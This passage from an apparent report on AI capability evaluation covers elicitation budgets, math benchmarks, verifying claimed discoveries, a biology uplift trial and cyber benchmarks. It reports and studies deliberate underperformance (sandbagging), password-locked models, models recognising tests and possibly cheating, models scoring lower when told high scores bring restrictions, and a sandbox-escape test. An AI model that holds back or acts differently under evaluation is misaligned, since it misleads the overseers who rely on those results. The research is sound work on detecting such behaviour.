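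Fowler and colleagues also calculated a more modest version, in which a selector sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. That cuts errors by 54% and brings average accuracy to 88.8%. The selector still needs each model's true probability of answering each question correctly. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which sells this kind of routing between models and so has a commercial interest in how large the possible gains are.

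The gain was smaller in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). Choosing the best of three models' answers to each of 615 questions raised the score from 88.4% to 92.8%, which cut the shortfall from 100% by a little over a third. With three models instead of 21, there were fewer answers to choose from.

Picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. Fowler and colleagues correct for this in *The Capability Frontier*, and the same problem arises in ordinary elicitation. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. The best prompt will score about 59% on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another.

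### Larger budgets

An agent can use more computing to make extra attempts or to make one longer attempt, with time to explore and fix its mistakes. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, reports how agents' scores changed when it varied the number of tokens they could use. Agents needed a budget of 10 million tokens or more to solve about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

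Across software and cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones evaluators worry about. It also hides more of what new models can do than of what old models can do, because new models gained more from extra tokens.

UK AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. On the medical test HealthBench, the curve was flat, so a larger budget would have raised the score little. UK AISI thinks that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past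 a certain number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined.

#### Unsolved problems with a fixed budget

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. This makes correct answers easy to recognise, so a model can benefit from extra attempts.

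Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of \$300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra reportedly solved five:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
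|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | \$47 to \$271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | \$154 to \$249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than \$300, so the spending limit probably explains at least part of the difference. It is hard to say how much of it, because the setup varied too. All the attempts together cost over \$220,000, compared with roughly \$20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI still gives Astra's official score as 3%, which is the right figure for comparing models, since the others were tested without the extra spending.

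The other 63 problems got 172 attempts in total, fewer than three each on average. That is too few to rule much out. If Astra had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

Requiring a proof in Lean also gives the model a second task, which is to formalise the proof it has found. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it needed a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find a proof and still fail the benchmark because it lacked the resources to formalise it.

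Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions appeared in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A different, unreleased model produced those proofs, so they don't show that Astra could have found them. But within two months, the 3% figure from September was far too low as a measure of what AI could do with these problems.

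### Fine-tuning and planted abilities

Fine-tuning can recover abilities that no prompt has brought out, but a success is harder to interpret because the model may have learned the task from the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the ability, so they knew it was there. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

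| What the evaluator has | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|
| One correct demonstration of a task with long answers, such as programming | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model, in any number | Often only part of it |
| Correct demonstrations from another subject that was also locked | Usually as much as with mixed subjects |
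| Demonstrations from a subject that was never locked | Little |
| No demonstrations, but a way to grade the model's answers | Most of it if the model was sometimes right, and little or nothing if it hardly ever was |

The need for good demonstrations is a serious limitation, because nobody can write them if the model is better at the task than any available expert. The evaluator can still grade the model's own attempts and train it on the successes, a form of reinforcement learning, but this only works if some attempts succeed. In the version Greenblatt and colleagues ran, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each round. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would produce about 13 right answers per round to learn from, while one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would probably produce none in all 50 rounds.

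Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than planted ones. In a toy problem, undoing a lock took two to four times as much data when the lock was part of the model's training from the start as when it was added afterwards. The researchers had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

#### The Elicitation Game and its successors

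*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on password-locked models and on harder "circuit-broken" ones, which are trained further so that a missing password changes their internal activity as well as their answers. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. Steering, which adds something to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

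Le and colleagues overturned part of the verdict on steering. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered properly and when it held back, which gave them a direction $v$. They then set the activity $h$ along that direction to its value in the proper answers, $t^{*}$:

$$h \mapsto h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

On 11 password-locked models, this method recovered 94–101% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. In the model examined most closely, the ability returned abruptly once the value passed a threshold, and smaller values had no visible effect. This may be why earlier steering failed. On three of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It didn't work on circuit-broken models.

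For the password-locked models, $t^{*}$ came from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Its method instead supplies the start of the model's answer, which restores part of the ability, and uses this partly restored ability as the reference. *Activation Flow* (2026) needs only 40 correct answers. On grade-school science questions, it raised the average accuracy of six locked models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning. These methods require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have.

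#### A blind trial

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could spot a model that was holding back. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team, which didn't know which two, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't holding back. After another 80 hours, with fine-tuning allowed, it classified two correctly.

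Yet fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task had restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Demonstrations of tasks they weren't underperforming on didn't do this, which fits Greenblatt and colleagues' result for subjects that were never locked. The honest models' scores sometimes rose too, which helped mislead the second team.

That confusion matters less in a capability evaluation than it did in the game, because the evaluator wants to know how well the model can do. The higher score is the better estimate of that, whether or not the model was holding back before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune on the test task as a precaution, but they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back for its own reasons.

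### When the model recognises a test

More attempts and larger budgets help only if the model tries. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models can tell tests from real use, notes that when a model recognises a test, it may deliberately underperform or use that knowledge to cheat.

Models sometimes recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking while working on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

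A model may recognise a test without acting differently, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Models can also recognise a test without saying so, so counting only the times they mention it can miss cases.

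Even a modest chance that a model is holding back weakens a negative result. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test would reveal it 90% of the time if the model tried. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2%. But if a model with the ability had a 30% chance of holding back, the chance would drop only to about 8%. Repeating the test would hardly help, because a model that holds back once may well do so every time. If it did, even unlimited repetition would leave the chance at 7%.

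The 30% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate for current models. Fine-tuning on correct answers is the best available check, since it recovered full performance from models that researchers had trained to hold back. Hua and colleagues, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

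### Reporting a negative result

NAAIMES treats elicitation experiments as part of designing an evaluation, before the main run. This order also helps with reporting, because the evaluator can state in advance how much elicitation effort will have been made if the model fails. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a capability score, and a report that a capability was "not found" needs to be restricted in the same way.

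A usable claim might read: "With its safeguards off and access to the web and a code interpreter, the model failed all 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt." The report should also give the exact model version, the prompts, what memory the harness gave the model, and how the evaluator recognised a correct answer. It should plot scores against budget and note whether they were still rising at the largest budget. If the model was fine-tuned, readers need to know how many demonstrations were used, who wrote them and whether they covered the task itself. The report should also include any signs that the model recognised the test, and evidence that someone can complete the tasks, since a broken task produces failures too.

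The evaluator can also run the same procedure on a copy of the model with a similar planted ability. If the procedure doesn't recover the planted ability, then failing to find an ability in the original model is little evidence that the model lacks it.

The evaluator has to make many more attempts than users will. By the rule of three, if all $n$ of the evaluator's attempts at a task fail, a user who makes $k$ attempts and can recognise success could still have a chance of up to roughly $3k/n$ of succeeding, as long as $3k/n$ is small. To get this limit below 5% for a user who makes 100 attempts, the evaluator would need about 6,000 failures on that task. With the 20 failures in the example, the upper limit per attempt is about 14%, and a user with that chance would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

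## Checking that a claimed capability is real

An evaluator who gives up too early misses an ability. Others make the opposite mistake and announce an ability that the model doesn't have, or has only slightly. Developers usually gain from such announcements, and outsiders often can't run the model. Before believing such a claim, a reader should ask whether anyone has reproduced the result, how many attempts it took, whether the answer could already have been available to the model, how much people helped, what was possible without the model, and whether the ability is useful outside a test.

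### Getting the result again

An agent that works once may not work the next time. In a test Luebbert describes on Anthropic's website, her team asked several research agents to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database for virologists. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave the agents a deterministic retrieval tool, which always returns the same data for the same request. Someone who saw one good run without the tool could easily have concluded that the agents didn't need it.

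In mathematics, people can check a result without running the model again. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a famous problem in theoretical computer science) and an answer to a question in operator algebras open since the 1940s. OpenAI has not released the model or published its prompts, so even if mathematicians confirm that the theorems are true, they can't find out how reliably the model proves such things.

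#### What a Lean proof establishes

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). To formalise a result, someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. The word "sorry" marks a step that the writer has skipped. Quartz (2026) reported that ten proofs OpenAI released in August contained no "sorry". A careful reader also has Lean list the axioms used, because a writer can hide a gap by declaring the missing step an axiom.

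If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms it uses. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Lean's subtraction on whole numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "every odd number divisible by four is a perfect square" is true because no odd number is divisible by four. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* adds that experts still have to judge whether a formally correct result is new and who deserves credit for it.

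#### The mathematicians' verdicts

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that broke an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is an early count.

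In late November, Infobae reported several mathematicians' opinions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

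Most of these opinions seem to be first impressions of whatever papers people happened to open, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the proofs are wrong. A random sample would allow an estimate. If referees checked 60 randomly chosen unformalised manuscripts and found no fatal errors, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the share with fatal errors is below about 5%. Checking would be slow because the referees would first need to understand the papers, which are badly written.

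### Counting every attempt

OpenAI said it had spent less than \$2,000 on each of the ten August proofs. Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent \$2,000 on without solving them. If there were none, the model could solve almost anything of this kind for \$2,000. If there were 990, the real cost per solution was closer to \$200,000.

For the October release, OpenAI reported that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. Dividing the 372 published groups of results by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results. OpenAI said that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole run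 took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published group.

Failed attempts also matter because an imperfect check lets some wrong proofs through. If the model solved 400 of the problems, wrote a wrong proof for each of the other 3,600, and the check accepted 2% of those, about 15% of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

It also matters who chose the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians found some of them so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. A model that picks its own problems can favour ones it is likely to solve, much as GPT-4o did well on the tasks it had invented.

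Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Another remedy is to have outsiders choose the problems in advance. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in February the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. When the list is public, readers can notice if a developer leaves out a failure, but the developer should still report how many times it tried each problem.

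### Did the model already know the answer?

When test questions have leaked into a model's training data, a high score can reflect memory instead of skill. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and scores 60% overall, it got only half of the remaining questions right.

The most direct way to check whether a model has memorised a test is to search its training data for long runs of words from the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search misses translations and paraphrases. An outsider can change the names and numbers in the questions, keeping them equally hard, and see whether the score drops. This would have been a good way to check GPT-4o's solution to the zebra puzzle. Outsiders can also compare the model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. A lower score on the newer questions suggests memorisation, but those questions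 may also be harder.

There is also a statistical test for anyone who can read off the probabilities that a model gives to a text. If the questions in a benchmark file come in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for the published order. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds the file in that order and in $m$ random ones. If the published order comes $r$-th from the top, the chance of it ranking at least that high by luck is

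$$p = \frac{r}{m+1}$$

If a model has never seen a test file, there is a 1% chance that it will assign the published order of the questions a higher probability than all 99 random orders. The test detects memorisation of the whole file, but it will miss a single answer that the model read on a blog.

For research problems, the evaluator also has to check whether anyone has already published a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another 11. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, immediately objected that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found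 existing papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared.

Part of the trouble was the word "found", which can mean either locating an existing solution or working out a new one. GPT-5 had still done something useful, because papers on such problems are scattered and use inconsistent terminology. The mathematician Terence Tao saw tedious work like literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Having a model search for an existing proof is therefore a good check before announcing a new one. Any list of open problems, including the one behind FrontierMath Erdős, may contain some that somebody has already solved.

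### Separating human help from the model's work

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They suggested looking for undescribed genes next to them. Nearly 950 agents searched for 21 hours, collected about 3,500 candidates and chose 20 to study closely. While reading a stretch of DNA as plain text, one agent noticed a short repeating sequence, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing.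 The instructions hadn't mentioned repeats. The agent measured the spacing, compared the pattern with known systems and the literature, and wrote a report for the researchers.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding". He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thinks information about the work may have reached the model through its training, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more and steered the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible, but says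 he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took anything.

Anthropic's account contradicts the second explanation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the company says its researchers only wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, acknowledged that two groups can discover the same thing independently.

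Finkelstein also noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. The instruction to look at this family of enzymes and the genes beside it was only one sentence long, but it reflected an expert's choice. If the account of the search is accurate, though, noticing the repeats was the agent's own contribution and went beyond carrying out instructions.

Anthropic could test the training explanation by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his files. If that model also found the repeats, his files weren't necessary. The company could test how much the experts mattered by having people from another field write the instructions. Any repeat search would have to be about as large as the original, because only one of nearly 950 agents found the pattern. Anthropic could also publish the full logs, which would show any human intervention during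 the 21 hours.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims the repeats and a partner protein of unknown function are new. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but so far the evidence consists of an interesting pattern in DNA and some early experiments.

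OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the division of labour more precisely for the ten August proofs. According to OpenAI, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Readers still have to take the company's word for this. In September two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas in its claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. OpenAI denied it. Lean can't settle such a dispute because it checks whether a proof is correct, not who had the idea.

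### Comparing with a baseline

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* claims that Claude can design protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) at least as well as leading human experts. The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a 40% success rate on one target, almost 11 times the 3.7% rate for people in an earlier competition. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, gives success rates of 22–35% for the Claude models, 1.5 to 3.5 times the typical rate of 10–15%.

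Outside laboratories made and measured the proteins, so Anthropic couldn't influence the measurements. But the entrants in the earlier competition may have had older software, less time or less experience, and Claude worked from a prompt that an expert had written. A fairer comparison would give experts the same targets, tools and deadline as Claude. Another group should use the design software without Claude, to show how much of the success comes from the software.

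Comparisons of speed need the same care. Claude Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample in 19 minutes, while the laboratory's own report took four days, but most of those four days may have been spent waiting. Anthropic estimates that the enzyme search would have taken an expert weeks or months. The 950 agents finished it in 21 hours, which adds up to as much as 20,000 agent-hours, so the search took far less calendar time but perhaps no less effort.

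### Testing outside the benchmark

A model can do well on written tests without being much help to its users. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on several written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help in a physical laboratory, using a virus common in gene therapy.

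The participants were 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and everyone received four hours of training in using them. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. They were given goals but no protocols, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

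Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome before the trial. It was the share of participants who completed the three middle tasks, which are the core of the process.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

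The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was one person. The group with models did better at growing cells, though the difference was just short of statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended regularly, but that comparison is weaker because regular attendance was not randomly assigned.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, or from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%, which is suggestive. But because they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion numbers, it deserves less weight than the comparison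 they had planned.

The trial therefore didn't show uplift, and it was too small to exclude it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The number of people needed per group is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

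where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people per group, four times as many as this one had.

Partial progress was more informative than the final result, as it was with the arithmetic tasks that models seemed to master suddenly. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This group also successfully grew cells about six days earlier.

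In the chat logs, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners have trouble spotting such mistakes. This may partly explain why the models didn't help more. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Two in five people with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photo of sick-looking cells is an obvious thing to ask about. More practised users might have got more out of the same models.

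The study also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was available only for about the last third of the sessions. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to briefly trained beginners using those models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Grading the evidence

The cases fit on a scale with six grades:

| Grade | What the evidence consists of | Example | What remains unknown |
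|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anecdote | Someone describes a striking result | Stories of GPT-4's base model naming authors | Whether it happened as told, and how often it fails |
| 2. Inspectable result | Others can examine the output, but its novelty or the human role is in dispute | The enzyme system | How much the model did, and whether it already knew |
| 3. Verified result | Independent checks confirm that the output is right and new | A manuscript with a complete Lean proof, once mathematicians have checked its formal statement and the literature | How often the model succeeds, and at what cost |
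| 4. Measured rate | A known number of attempts on material that the model can't have memorised | The test on 15,000 anonymous conference reviews | Whether the ability makes a difference in practice |
| 5. Controlled result | A randomised comparison with a baseline, under realistic conditions | Hong and colleagues' trial | Whether the result holds for other people and models |
| 6. Replicated controlled result | Another team repeats the comparison and gets a similar result | None of these cases | How far it applies to newer models |

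The claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems was at grade 1 and failed the first check. The claim that models can name authors rose from grade 1 to grade 4 once researchers counted the failures.

A high grade doesn't mean that the ability is large, or even exists. Hong and colleagues' trial is at grade 5 because of its design, although its result was inconclusive. The grade needed also depends on the type of claim. One verified proof is enough to show that a model can prove a new theorem, but showing that a model helps beginners in the laboratory requires a comparison with beginners working without it.

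Grade 6 is too strict a requirement for taking precautions against a dangerous ability, because meeting it can take too long. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models.

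## Turning a new capability into a test

Checking a claim can show that one model has an ability, but comparing models, or noticing that the next one is better, requires a repeatable test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was better at attacking software than public benchmarks could then measure. Within seven weeks, researchers had published two new benchmarks and updated an existing one.

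### A by-product of better coding

To attack software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that could let someone in, and then develop an exploit, which is a working way to use it. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits, according to The Indian Express' *Mythos shock*.

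In an announcement quoted by The Indian Express, Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the model's restricted release, also attributes them to its coding and reasoning skills.

This is plausible, since understanding a flaw well enough to repair it is much of the work of exploiting it. But outsiders can't check it, and "not explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the general coding tasks included security exercises. If Anthropic is right, a developer can't prevent such an ability by leaving it out of the training plan, and should test for it after any large improvement in coding.

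Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and software maintainers, to help them secure their systems. It made this decision without an adequate benchmark. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough at the time, so Anthropic had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and try to exploit them.

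### How the old tests ran out

Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions held before AI models were good at them. The best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview then solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models.

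In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his firm had already judged public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025. Its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. But Armadin had used additional training and human expertise, so ordinary models may still have had room to improve, as their Cybench scores suggest. Slater also has a commercial reason to dismiss the benchmarks, since his company sells a competing kind of testing.

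A test can be saturated at a score well below 100%. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known flaws and asks it to crash the software using each one. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the benchmark as essentially saturated. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague, and the instructions don't make it clear that only the described flaw counts. If any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time, so many of their recorded failures are crashes caused by a different flaw.

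Saturation also confused the public argument about Mythos Preview. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI found that many of those benchmarks were too close to saturation to show a gap. People also used one name for two models, an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5 and a stronger one that Anthropic's partners received in April. The April version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on harder tests.

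### UK AISI's simulated network

Puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

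AISI tested a newer version in May, and it completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts are too few to say much about the difference, because results at least this far apart would occur about 37% of the time if both versions were equally good. A second network, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence, because no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

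Shah writes that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities". But if Epoch AI has identified the versions correctly, partners had been using the "newer" one since April. AISI's second test would then show a difference between two versions that already existed, rather than a month of progress.

The first version failed on Cooling Tower, a network that simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. As AISI points out, this doesn't necessarily mean that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. Any test with a fixed sequence of tasks has this problem, and a builder can reduce it by also letting models start from later points.

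Both networks lacked active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In another outside test, reported by Anthropic, an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running software. AISI expects undefended networks to stop distinguishing between the best models, and plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its tests.

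### Tests built since

Anthropic turned its Firefox experiment into a test in which a model gets five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. The model scores 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for running code of its choice. Cheng and colleagues also report results from two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and from an updated version of SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop. SCONE-bench uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency.

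| Test | Tasks | Scoring | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 repaired flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to full control | Full control in 21 of 41 | None for any other model in the same harness |
| ExploitGym | 898 repaired flaws in widely used software | Success or failure, with a two-hour limit | 157 successes | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
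| SCONE-bench, updated | 12 smart contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026 | Simulated money taken, best of eight attempts | All 12, about \$35 million | About \$20 million for the next best model |

Anthropic ran its own models on these tests, so the results are not fully independent, but ExploitBench's makers checked the transcripts. OpenAI used ExploitGym in July, in the evaluation during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. By September, about five months after Mythos Preview's cyber skills came as a surprise, Anthropic was routinely reporting results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test for its newest models.

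### Choosing the ability and the tasks

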